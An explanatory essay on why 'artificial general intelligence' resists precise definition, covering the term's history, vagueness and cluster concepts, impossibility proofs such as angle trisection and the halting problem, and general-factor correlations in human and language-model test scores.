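# Why artificial general intelligence is hard to define precisely, and whether a vague target can be proved impossible

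## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and what would a precise definition be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly the breadth of ability that people have. An ordinary person can add up a bill, follow a recipe, learn to drive and talk a friend out of a bad idea. A pocket calculator lacks this breadth because it can only do arithmetic, though it does that far better than any person.

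People disagree about whether AGI already exists. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, suggested that AGI had arrived, or was about to, with the release of a model called Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, replied that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others present systems still lack essential faculties. People on both sides can try the same system and read the same test scores, but they disagree in large part because they define the term differently.

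### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories and highly capable machines would set off an arms race. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as machines that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that armies and factories can use almost anywhere they would otherwise need a human mind. The machines did not have to be conscious or designed like the brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

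The phrase became popular only after other people came up with it independently. Around 2002, AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, Goertzel recalled that his working title was "Real AI", which he thought too edgy because a program that does one thing well is also real AI in its own way. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

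The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using a rival term, "strong AI", for much the same idea. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gave two reasons for not choosing it. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed a rude name for existing systems when one of them, IBM's Deep Blue, played very strong chess. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

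In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described the term "AGI" as a reaction by researchers who felt that their colleagues were training computers to master single tasks and losing sight of the original goal, a broadly capable machine. Deep Blue, which had beaten the grandmaster Garry Kasparov at chess, was the kind of system they were reacting against. People call such single-task systems "narrow AI". Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, remembers "AGI" as a pejorative that split researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time, although much of the "narrow" work later fed into more capable systems.

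Gubrud needed a word for whatever would let a war machine run without people, and Goertzel needed a book title. Neither was trying to define exactly what counts as AGI. Goertzel finds fault with all three words in the term. "Artificial" suggests a tool, and in his view AGI is not only about building tools. He thinks no real system will ever be totally general, because every system is better at some kinds of problem than at others. He also says nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. Legg later helped to collect more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

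### Describing intelligence, or testing for it

Researchers wanted to describe intelligence precisely long before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for support for ten men to spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College working on what they called "artificial intelligence". Their request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, based the project on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

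The conjecture is about each feature of intelligence separately. The four men mentioned using language, forming abstractions, solving problems that only people could then solve, and self-improvement. Someone could describe each of these exactly and still have no rule for how many a machine needs, or how well it must do them, to count as intelligent. The four men also didn't claim to have exact descriptions. They thought that some types of abstraction could be defined distinctly and others less so, and they admitted that nobody had very precisely formulated the idea that human thought consists largely of manipulating words by rules.

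McCarthy and colleagues call a problem well-defined if one can test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. Finding a move that gives checkmate is well-defined in this sense, because a simple program can check any proposed move. Building a machine with general intelligence is not, at least not yet, because nobody has a mechanical test for such a machine whose results everyone would accept.

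Five years earlier, the mathematician Alan Turing had taken a different approach. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he opened with the question "Can machines think?" and said he should begin by defining "machine" and "think", but he declined to do so. He reasoned that if common usage fixed the meanings of the words, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He therefore replaced it with a related question that he could put in clearer words.

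Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with one about a party game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions.

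Turing still had to define "machine". He wanted to allow every engineering technique, to allow machines whose own builders could not explain how they worked, and to exclude human beings born in the usual manner. These wishes were hard to satisfy together, because a biologist might one day find a technique for growing a complete person from a single skin cell, and nobody would call that building a thinking machine. Turing therefore dropped the first wish and admitted only digital computers. His question covered imaginable computers, not only those then in operation.

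This gave Turing a question that an experiment could help answer, but it risked losing the connection with his original question. He called the original too meaningless to deserve discussion, but conceded that he could not abandon it entirely, because people would disagree about whether the substitute was fair. He also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still imitate a person badly. He thought this objection was very strong, and replied only that it need not worry anyone if some machine does play the game well. Success in the game would then be evidence that a machine thinks, but failure would not show that it doesn't.

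### What a definition does

The standard terms for describing this lopsidedness are "necessary condition" and "sufficient condition." A definition of a general term fixes which things the term covers, classically by stating conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. A necessary condition is one that everything covered by the term must meet. A sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself for the term to apply.

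Leaving aside aunts by marriage, "aunt" can be defined as the sister of a parent. This works as a definition because the condition is both necessary and sufficient. Given the facts about a family, it sorts everyone into the child's aunts and everybody else. Being female is necessary but not sufficient, since many women have no nephews or nieces. Being a mother's sister is sufficient but not necessary, since a father's sisters are aunts too.

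Turing's game offers, at best, a sufficient condition for thinking, and proposed sufficient conditions for intelligence have a poor record. MIRI's *What is AGI?* cites a 1958 claim by Allen Newell and colleagues, who were among the founders of AI, that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They acknowledged that some trick might produce excellent chess without teaching anyone much about human thought, but they didn't foresee one. Machines later surpassed the best human players but could do little else, which showed that grandmaster chess is not sufficient for general intelligence.

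A counterexample can refute only some definitions, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates definitions by their purpose. A descriptive definition has to fit the way people already use the word, so a single case it misclassifies counts against it. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning and doesn't have to match earlier usage. What the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication falls between the two, because it respects the central uses of a term and stipulates the rest. For example, people once used "foot" for a rough length, and someone who says "let one foot be the present length of that rod" has explicated it.

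A definition of "AGI" can stipulate a new meaning or describe what people already mean by the term, and the choice affects what can be concluded from claims about AGI. A company can define AGI as a program that scores 90 per cent on a certain exam, and nobody can call that stipulation false. But if the company then announces that it has built AGI, or a critic proves that no program can score 90 per cent, neither has shown anything about the machine other people had in mind. To do that, the definition would also have to fit what people already meant by the term.

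### Ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness

Terms can fall short of an exact definition for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) uses the example of "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sporting equipment. A writer can resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend.

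A term is underspecified when it leaves out a detail that the listener needs. Somebody who hears that Safia is tall may want to ask who she is being compared with, because a height that is remarkable in a ten-year-old is ordinary in a professional basketball player. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which does not state whether the meat should come cooked. A customer will object if a waiter brings it raw but not if a butcher does. "Filet mignon" means the same thing in the restaurant and in the shop, but the unstated detail changes, and the speaker can fix this by stating it.

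Vagueness remains after both remedies. A vague term has borderline cases, where neither "yes" nor "no" clearly applies even when all the facts are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of a man 1.8 metres in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him more accurately would not help. Naming a comparison group would only shift the borderline cases to other heights, and there is normally no exact point where they begin. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) contrasts vague terms with numbers. Counting Mary's siblings is enough to check whether she has 11, but someone who has counted them may still not know whether she has many.

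The term "artificial general intelligence" has all of these faults. It is ambiguous. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use it to mean superintelligence, a machine well beyond the human level, while others use it to ask whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. He would separate a system's level of intelligence from its generality. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but, in his view, general.

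The term also doesn't specify which people a system must match, at which tasks, or after how much training. Mitchell told Scientific American that the tasks usually included have changed over the years. When it became obvious that machines would continue to handle physical objects poorly, common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The AI researcher Joscha Bach is stricter than most about training, holding that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. He and Agüera y Arcas could agree on every fact about a language model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

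Suppose two people agree that they mean breadth of ability and not consciousness, and that they will compare the machine with an ordinary adult doing desk work after a stated amount of training. They still have to decide how many kinds of work the machine must manage, how well it must do each, and whether brilliance at one makes up for incompetence at another. "Tall" has a single scale, but Égré lists "intelligent", as applied to behaviour, among the words that are vague in several dimensions, because it doesn't specify which qualities matter or how to combine them. In this it resembles what philosophers call a cluster concept, which people apply to anything that has enough features from a loose list, none of them required. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to have had a borderline region in mind when he told an interviewer in 2024 that the two of them would probably not agree on the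 month, or even the year, in which AGI arrived.

Anyone can make "tall" exact by choosing a cutoff. For grown men, "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are both reasonable choices. Each is a sharpening, which is an admissible way of making a vague term exact without changing its clear cases. "Taller than 120 cm" is not a sharpening, because it would count plainly short men as tall. The meaning of "tall" rules out 120 cm, but it gives no reason to prefer 185 to 186.

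Proving that something is impossible seems to require a more precise definition than this. A negative theorem is a proof that nothing, or nothing of a stated kind, meets a stated requirement. For instance, there is no largest whole number, because adding one to any whole number gives a larger one. That proof depends on everyone knowing exactly what "largest whole number" means.

By 2013, MIRI had heard the objection that AGI is too ill-defined for anyone to say much about it. It replied that people had done useful work on numbers and self-driving cars before they had precise definitions of either. This is a good defence of people trying to build something, because an engineer can start from a rough target and correct it along the way. It is less helpful to someone who claims that AGI cannot exist. That claim covers every machine anyone could ever build, and a critic can say that the proof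 was about a different target. This raises the questions of why AGI is still hard to define exactly after so many attempts, and whether anyone can prove it impossible without an exact definition.

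## How does mathematics prove that something cannot be done?

To prove that nothing meets a requirement, a mathematician has to rule out every candidate, including those nobody has thought of. This is easiest when the requirement is exact from the start, as it was when Greek geometers tried to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In the 1920s logicians were looking for a definite method for deciding whether a logical formula is provable, but they could describe what counted as a method only loosely. Some of them suspected that none existed, but nobody could prove it until someone had defined "method" exactly.

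### Trisecting an angle

The geometer starts with two points and calls the distance between them 1. She may draw a straight line through any two points she already has, and a circle centred on one of her points and passing through another. Wherever these lines and circles cross, she gains a new point. She must reach the answer exactly, in a finite number of steps.

Some angles are easy to trisect under these rules. A third of a right angle is 30°, which she can get by halving a corner of an equilateral triangle. But the task was to trisect any angle, so a single angle that no construction can trisect is enough to make it impossible. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that such angles exist, and 60° is one of them. He did this by turning a question about drawing into one about numbers. In modern terms, the proof goes as follows.

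Suppose the geometer could trisect every angle. She can draw a 60° angle by constructing an equilateral triangle, so she could also draw a 20° angle. She could then draw a circle of radius 1 around the corner of the 20° angle and, from the point where one arm crosses the circle, drop a perpendicular to the other arm. The perpendicular would meet that arm at a distance of exactly cos 20°, or about 0.94, from the corner, so she would have constructed a length of cos 20°.

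A standard formula in trigonometry gives cos 3θ = 4 cos³ θ − 3 cos θ. Take θ to be 20° and write x for cos 20°. Since cos 60° is ½, the formula becomes 4x³ − 3x = ½, and doubling both sides and rearranging gives

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

This cubic is irreducible over the rationals, meaning that it cannot be factored into polynomials of lower degree whose coefficients are fractions of whole numbers. If it could, one of the factors would be linear, and the equation would have a fraction as a root. Substituting y = 2x turns the equation into y³ − 3y − 1 = 0. If x were a fraction, y would be one too, and we could write it in lowest terms as p/q. Multiplying through by q³ then gives p³ − 3pq² − q³ = 0. Any prime that divides q must therefore divide p³, and so p, and any prime that divides p must likewise divide q. But p and q have no prime factor in common, so neither has any, and y can only be 1 or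 −1. The left-hand side is −3 when y = 1 and 1 when y = −1, so no fraction solves the equation.

The degree of a number is the degree of the lowest-degree polynomial equation with rational coefficients that it satisfies. The degree of √2 is 2 because it satisfies x² − 2 = 0 and no such equation of lower degree. The cubic for cos 20° is irreducible, so cos 20° has degree 3.

The next step is to work out which degrees a constructible length can have. Finding where two lines cross takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Finding where a circle crosses a line or another circle means solving a quadratic equation, which may also take a square root. So every constructible length can be calculated from whole numbers using these five operations.

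Suppose the first square root she needs is √2. All her numbers so far have the form a + b√2, where a and b are rational, so she can build them from two blocks, 1 and √2. If she then needs √3, her blocks become 1, √2, √3 and √6. Each new square root either adds nothing or doubles the number of blocks, so that number is always a power of two. By a standard theorem of algebra, the degree of any number in such a collection divides the number of blocks, so the degree of a constructible length must also be a power of two. The degree of cos 20° is 3, so nobody can construct it, or trisect a 60° angle, with these tools.

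Wantzel's proof covers constructions of any length. He didn't have to examine them one by one, because the rules allow only a few kinds of step and he knew what each kind could produce.

### The same task with a marked ruler

If the geometer makes two marks on her straightedge, she can trisect the angle after all, by a method usually credited to Archimedes. She draws a circle centered on the corner of the angle, O, with a radius equal to the distance between the marks. The arms of the angle cross this circle at A and B. She extends the line AO through O and past the far side of the circle. Then she lays the straightedge through B and adjusts it until one mark is on the circle, at D, and the other is on the extended line, at C, with D between C and B. The angle at C is a third of the original angle.

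This is because CD, DO and OB all have the same length. Call the angle at C α. Triangle CDO has two equal sides, so its angle at O is also α. The angle ODB is an exterior angle of that triangle, so it equals α + α, or 2α. Triangle ODB also has two equal sides, so its angle at B is 2α. The original angle AOB is an exterior angle of the large triangle COB, so it equals α + 2α, or 3α. The method works for any acute angle. The geometer can split a larger angle into right angles, which she already knows how to trisect, and an acute remainder.

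Wantzel's theorem still holds because it doesn't cover adjusting a marked ruler in this way. That adjustment amounts to solving a cubic equation in one step, while a step with a compass and unmarked straightedge solves a quadratic at most.

The limits on steps and accuracy matter too. A geometer can find a quarter of any angle by halving it twice, so she can get 15° from 60°. If she adds a quarter of that 15°, then a quarter of the piece she just added, and so on, she gets 18.75°, then about 19.69°, and can come as close to 20° as she likes. The result is accurate enough for carpentry well before the tenth step, but this method never gives exactly 20° in a finite number of steps. "Nobody can trisect an angle" is therefore true only as shorthand for a claim that specifies the allowed tools, the number of steps, and the required accuracy.

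### A method that nobody could define

The logicians' problem had no such list of permitted steps. It concerned first-order logic, which they called the functional calculus, a formal language for statements built from words such as "and", "not", "all" and "some". A formula is provable if someone can derive it from certain axioms by certain rules. The Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem", was to find a definite method for deciding whether any given formula is provable. In 1928 David Hilbert, the most influential mathematician of the time, and his assistant Wilhelm Ackermann called this the main problem of mathematical logic.

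A decision method would have been very useful because it would have shown whether a proof exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* explains that a mathematician who looks for a proof and fails does not know whether there is none or whether she has missed it. Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann compared such a method to the philosophers' stone and imagined handing over the proving of theorems to "mathematical laborers".

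Logicians already had methods for parts of the language. They could use a truth table for formulas built only from whole statements and words such as "and", "or" and "not". To test "A or not A", they would check whether the formula is true both when A is true and when A is false. A formula with ten letters needs 1,024 such checks, which are tedious but take no insight. Leopold Löwenheim had found another method in 1915 for formulas that mention properties of single things but no relations between them.

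People could see that these were methods without a definition of "method", by reading the instructions and checking that they always gave the right answer. They would have recognised a method for the whole language in the same way if Hilbert and Ackermann had found one.

Those who suspected that there was no such method had a harder task. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy said in 1928 that he did not expect one, and called this fortunate because mathematicians would otherwise have nothing left to do, but this did not prove that he was right. John von Neumann also thought there was no method, and admitted that he had "no clue whatsoever" how anyone would prove it. Showing that particular methods failed would not have been enough, because somebody could always propose another.

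One clear example is enough to prove that something is possible, even if the term in question has a blurred boundary. A man two metres tall proves that there is a tall man in the room, wherever "tall" begins. To prove that there is no tall man in the room, we need a height below which nobody could count as tall, and we have to show that every man in the room is below it. In general, a proof of impossibility needs a bound that covers everything that could count. The bound can also cover things that don't count, because if nothing in a larger class succeeds, nothing in a smaller class inside it does either, but the proof has a gap if the bound leaves out even one thing that counts.

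Behmann had said that the method must involve only mechanical calculation according to given instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) spells out what logicians had in mind. An effective method has finitely many exact instructions, gives the result in finitely many steps, can in principle be carried out by a person with only pencil and paper, and takes no insight or ingenuity. These conditions are good enough for recognising a truth table as a method, but they don't provide the kind of bound von Neumann needed, because they leave "insight" unexplained. *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) points out that Hilbert had no formal account of which operations were allowed.

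### Turing's analysis of a person calculating

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked what such a person can do while calculating. He simplified the work step by step, arguing at each step that he had removed nothing essential.

People usually calculate on sheets of paper, but they never need the paper's two dimensions, so Turing replaced the sheets with a long tape divided into squares, with at most one symbol on each. He allowed only finitely many different symbols, because in an infinite set some would be too alike to tell apart. This limit matters little, since a person can write a string of simple symbols instead of a new one, as we do with large numbers.

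Next Turing limited how much the person can take in at once. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number; they have to compare them digit by digit. So there is a fixed limit on how many squares the person can observe at one moment, and on how far their attention can move in one step. What they do next depends only on the symbols they are observing and their state of mind, and Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind need to be considered.

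That last assumption is the most open to doubt, and Turing offered a way to avoid it. A person can always stop work and forget about it, as long as they leave a note explaining how to continue. If they do only one step at each sitting, the note has to contain instructions for the next step and for writing the next note. Everything about the state of mind that matters to the calculation is then on paper, where anyone can inspect it.

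A machine can do what is left. A Turing machine, as it is now called, reads one square of a tape at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal states. A table lists what it does for each combination of state and symbol. It can print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving a blank square after each. A person who can observe several squares at once has only an advantage in speed, because the machine can visit those squares one after another.

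A machine's table is finite text, so Turing could turn every machine into a whole number. The machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately becomes a 47-digit number. He also described a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and does whatever that machine would do. One machine can therefore work on the description of another, which makes the next argument possible.

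### The halting argument

Some machines finish their work and stop, and others run forever. A machine that could determine which ones stop would be useful. The logician Martin Davis formulated this as the halting problem in the early 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Turing's own argument was about a slightly different question, but Davis's version is simpler.

Suppose there is a machine H that, given the description of any machine and an input for it, always determines correctly, in finitely many steps, whether that machine halts on that input, and prints "halts" or "runs forever" accordingly.

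Anyone who had H could use it to build another machine, D. D takes the description of a machine M as input and uses H to find out whether M would halt if given its own description. If H prints "halts", D loops forever. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.

D can take its own description as input. If D then halts, H must have printed "halts", since H is always right, but that output sends D into an endless loop. If D runs forever, H must have printed "runs forever", but that output makes D stop. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so D cannot exist. D would be easy to build if we had H, so H cannot exist either.

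Turing considered machines designed to print an endless sequence of digits, and asked whether a machine could determine which of them actually print forever. Suppose one could. Then another machine could go through the whole numbers in order, test whether each describes a machine that prints forever, and copy out the first digit of the first such machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. Eventually it reaches the number that describes itself. If the test comes out negative, the machine skips that number and goes on printing forever, so the result is wrong. If the test comes out positive, the machine has to copy a digit of its own that it has not yet worked out, and it can only work out that digit by copying it. It gets stuck and stops printing, so that result is wrong too.

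Turing used this to prove that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. (Rice's theorem later extended such results to every property that depends only on a program's outputs and that some programs have and others lack.) He then wrote, for each machine, a logical formula that describes the machine's table and states that the machine prints a 0 at some point. He proved that this formula is provable exactly when the machine does print a 0. A machine that could decide which formulas are provable could therefore decide which machines print a 0, so no such machine can exist.

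So no Turing machine solves the Entscheidungsproblem. This is as much a theorem as Wantzel's, but Hilbert and Ackermann had asked for a method, not specifically a Turing machine.

### The Church-Turing thesis and its evidence

The missing step is the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever can be calculated by following fixed rules. It is partly named after Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton who published his own negative answer to the Entscheidungsproblem a few months before Turing. Church proposed two exact replacements for the informal idea of a calculable function, without mentioning machines. These were the lambda-definable functions, which people calculate by repeatedly substituting one expression into another according to fixed rules, and the recursive functions, which they calculate from systems of equations.

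Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the lambda-definable functions of positive whole numbers are exactly the recursive ones. Turing added an appendix to his paper outlining a proof that his machines compute the same functions. Every serious attempt since then to capture the idea has led to the same class. This agreement is one reason for accepting the thesis. Another is that a Turing machine can compute every function that people have recognised as calculable by rule and then examined.

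Neither reason is conclusive. Logicians once thought that a smaller class, the primitive recursive functions, might include everything calculable. In 1928 Ackermann described a function outside that class that anyone could calculate by rule. The definitions might also agree because the people who wrote them all overlooked the same thing. The logician Georg Kreisel raised this possibility when he asked, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?"

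For this reason Dershowitz and Gurevich consider Turing's analysis of the person calculating by far the strongest support. Turing argues from what following rules involves, not just from past success. His analysis also persuaded the logician Kurt Gödel, who had called Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory. But Gödel later objected that the mind is constantly developing, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. Dershowitz and Gurevich also wonder whether strings of symbols on a tape can represent every elaborate structure a calculation might use.

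The thesis is about people following rules. Shagrir's *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines* describes this as the dominant reading of what Turing and Church meant in 1936. Whether some physical device could do more is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an imaginary machine that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. To find out whether a given Turing machine halts, the imaginary machine writes 0 on a certain square, imitates the Turing machine, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the Turing machine halts. After two moments the square holds the right answer. Nobody has built such a device, and the laws of physics may forbid it, but the halting argument does not rule it out, just as Wantzel's proof does not rule out a marked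 ruler.

### Can anyone prove the thesis?

Kleene thought the Church-Turing thesis could not be proved. One side of it is an exact idea and the other is, as he put it, a somewhat vague intuitive one, and he did not see how a proof could connect them. The logician Elliott Mendelson replied that this cannot be right as it stands, because everyone accepts an argument for the converse. If a Turing machine computes a function, then there is a method for calculating it, which is to follow the machine's table by hand. This argument is a proof even though "method" is an informal term.

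It is also the easy direction, because Mendelson only had to point to a clear case of a method, and a clear case is easy to recognise, as the truth table was. The negative answer to the Entscheidungsproblem depends on the other direction, that Turing machines can carry out every method.

Dershowitz and Gurevich claim to have proved this harder direction for functions of whole numbers, from four postulates about calculation. First, a calculation moves through a sequence of separate states. Second, each state is a mathematical structure, and the names of its elements don't matter. Third, a fixed, finite description governs every move from one state to the next. Fourth, only undeniably computable operations are available at the start, which prevents anyone from building in an answer to the halting problem. From these postulates they derive that any function calculated in this way is recursive.

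The derivation is rigorous, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it does not quite prove Church's thesis, because the result is about processes that satisfy the postulates and does not mention effective calculability. Someone who doubts that Turing machines cover every method can equally doubt that the postulates do, and will need to be persuaded some other way. The postulates may be easier to believe than the thesis, which would be progress, but the final step from the informal idea to the formal one remains. Turing acknowledged this step in his own work, writing that all arguments for his definition were bound to be appeals to intuition. He later placed a closely related thesis "between a theorem and a definition".

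There may also be a problem with the informal idea of computability. *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* (Rescorla, 2007) accepts the thesis but denies that Turing explained what computability is. Turing machines handle symbols, not numbers, so someone must specify which symbols stand for which numbers. If any pairing were allowed, one could choose numerals that already encode the answers to the halting problem, and a trivial machine could read them off. The pairing must therefore be computable, so the explanation relies on the notion it was meant to explain.

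*Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture* (Shapiro, 2006) uses the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's idea of open texture. A term has open texture if its established use doesn't settle whether it applies in some cases that nobody has yet considered. Turing had noticed something similar about "systematic method", which he compared to "vegetable". People understand "vegetable" well enough in ordinary use, but they may not know whether a tomato or a streptococcus is one. If "method" was like this before 1936, there may have been no complete set of methods for Turing to describe correctly or incorrectly. He would have been partly deciding what the word should mean, and no proof can show that such a decision is true.

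This doubt affects only the conclusion that no method solves the Entscheidungsproblem, not the theorem that no Turing machine does. Ackermann refuted the earlier proposal with a single example, and anyone could refute the thesis the same way, by writing down instructions that a person could plainly follow by rote but no Turing machine could carry out. No accepted example has appeared since 1936.

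## Why do the abilities grouped under "general intelligence" have no clear boundary?

Every serious attempt at an exact definition of "method" led to the same class of functions, but attempts to define general intelligence have not converged. One reason is that the phrase covers many abilities that usually occur together in people but often don't in machines.

### Words without a common feature

In his *Philosophical Investigations*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common (the passage is reprinted with a commentary in Shawver's *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*). Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it doesn't win or lose. Chess and tennis take different skills, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Wittgenstein concluded that no single feature makes all these things games.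 They resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do when some share a build and others a gait or an eye colour.

He considered the reply that games do share something, since each has at least one feature from the full list, but dismissed it as playing with words. The reply does indeed explain nothing about how people use "game". A similar list of abilities could still be useful in a proof of impossibility, because someone who showed that no machine can have any of them would not need to settle how many general intelligence requires.

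Wittgenstein also held that the boundary is missing because nobody has drawn one, not because people have failed to discover it. Anyone can draw one for a special purpose, such as by defining a pace as 75 cm, but people could measure a field in paces before anyone did that.

Wittgenstein's readers disagree about what he thought makes such a word apply to all its cases. Al Zoubi (2016), in *Wittgenstein and Family Concepts*, distinguishes an interpretation based on the similarities themselves from one based on history, in which people extend a word to new cases because they resemble old ones in some way. A further interpretation allows relations other than similarity. The historical interpretation fits "intelligent" quite well. People extended the word to chess programs because they resembled human thinkers in one way, and to language models because they resembled human thinkers in other ways,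 so the two kinds of program need not have much in common.

### Features that occur together for a reason

Richard Boyd, another philosopher, described a different kind of cluster. Robins typically have red breasts, sing and build nests, but a robin that never sings is still a robin. No single feature is required, yet the features go together because robins inherit them from common ancestors and breed with one another. Boyd called such a group a homeostatic property cluster, because something keeps its features together, much as a thermostat keeps a room near one temperature. The word "robin" is therefore informative, since someone who sees only the red breast can predict that the bird builds nests.

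In *On Boyd*, Hacking (1991) welcomed this theory but objected that Boyd had confused it with Wittgenstein's. Wittgenstein had meant to contrast words like "game" with the names of biological species. Nothing in nature has to keep the features of games together, and Hacking conjectured that social factors determine what many such words cover.

"Intelligence" has some features of both kinds of word. When we apply it to people, it works rather like "robin", because a person who is strong in one mental ability tends to be strong in others too.

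### How mental abilities go together in people

*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on all the others, however different the skills. The psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this pattern in 1904. John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found positive correlations in every one. A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise together perfectly. The correlations average about 0.6 between broad abilities, such as verbal knowledge and visuospatial processing, and are usually lower between single tests.

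Psychologists summarise the pattern with a general factor, usually written *g*. In its simplest form this is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share it captures is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With ten unrelated tests, the first factor would capture 10 per cent of the variance, because the sum of the scores could account for no more than any single test. With ten tests that correlate at one third, it would capture 40 per cent. Deary and colleagues report about that much for diverse tests taken by people with a wide range of ability. The pattern also holds outside rich Western countries. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* analysed 97 samples with 52,340 people in all, and the first factor captured an average of 45.9 per cent.

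The single word "intelligence" worked well for people because their abilities tend to go together. An employer who learned that an applicant was good at geometry could reasonably expect a better than average vocabulary. But the employer could be only moderately confident, because the general factor accounts for less than half of the variation in people's abilities. Some excellent mathematicians, for example, have poor memories.

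Nobody knows why the scores correlate. The most common interpretation, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, is that some general capacity affects performance on every test. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes a rival explanation, in which any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes. The scores would then correlate even if no general capacity existed. Either explanation could fit Boyd's account, which requires only that something keeps the features together. But both explanations are about human minds, so a machine built differently might not have the same cluster.

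The correlations also leave out the abilities that nearly everyone shares, because they describe only how people differ. Almost any adult can recognise a friend's face, remember yesterday's conversation and find the way home, whatever their score on a vocabulary test. These shared abilities matter as much as the correlations when someone calls a machine generally intelligent, and they are where machines differ most from people.

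### How they come apart in machines

Test scores correlate more strongly across language models than across people. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), the general factor captured 66 per cent of the variation between models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), all 28 pairs of scores correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. Among the 19 models with scores on a core set of five benchmarks, the general factor captured 90 per cent of the variation.

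Krakauer gives several reasons to be cautious about treating this as evidence that abilities are even more unified in machines. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which raises every correlation. Developers train their models on much the same text from the internet, and they also try to improve scores on the well-known benchmarks. A correlation also doesn't measure how good a model is at anything. If three successive models score 30, 60 and 90 per cent on a law exam and 1, 2 and 3 per cent on telling the time from a picture of a clock, the correlation is exactly 1, even though the best model still can't tell the time.

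Benchmark scores may also be becoming less closely related. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise in models that reason at length. The later group contained only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

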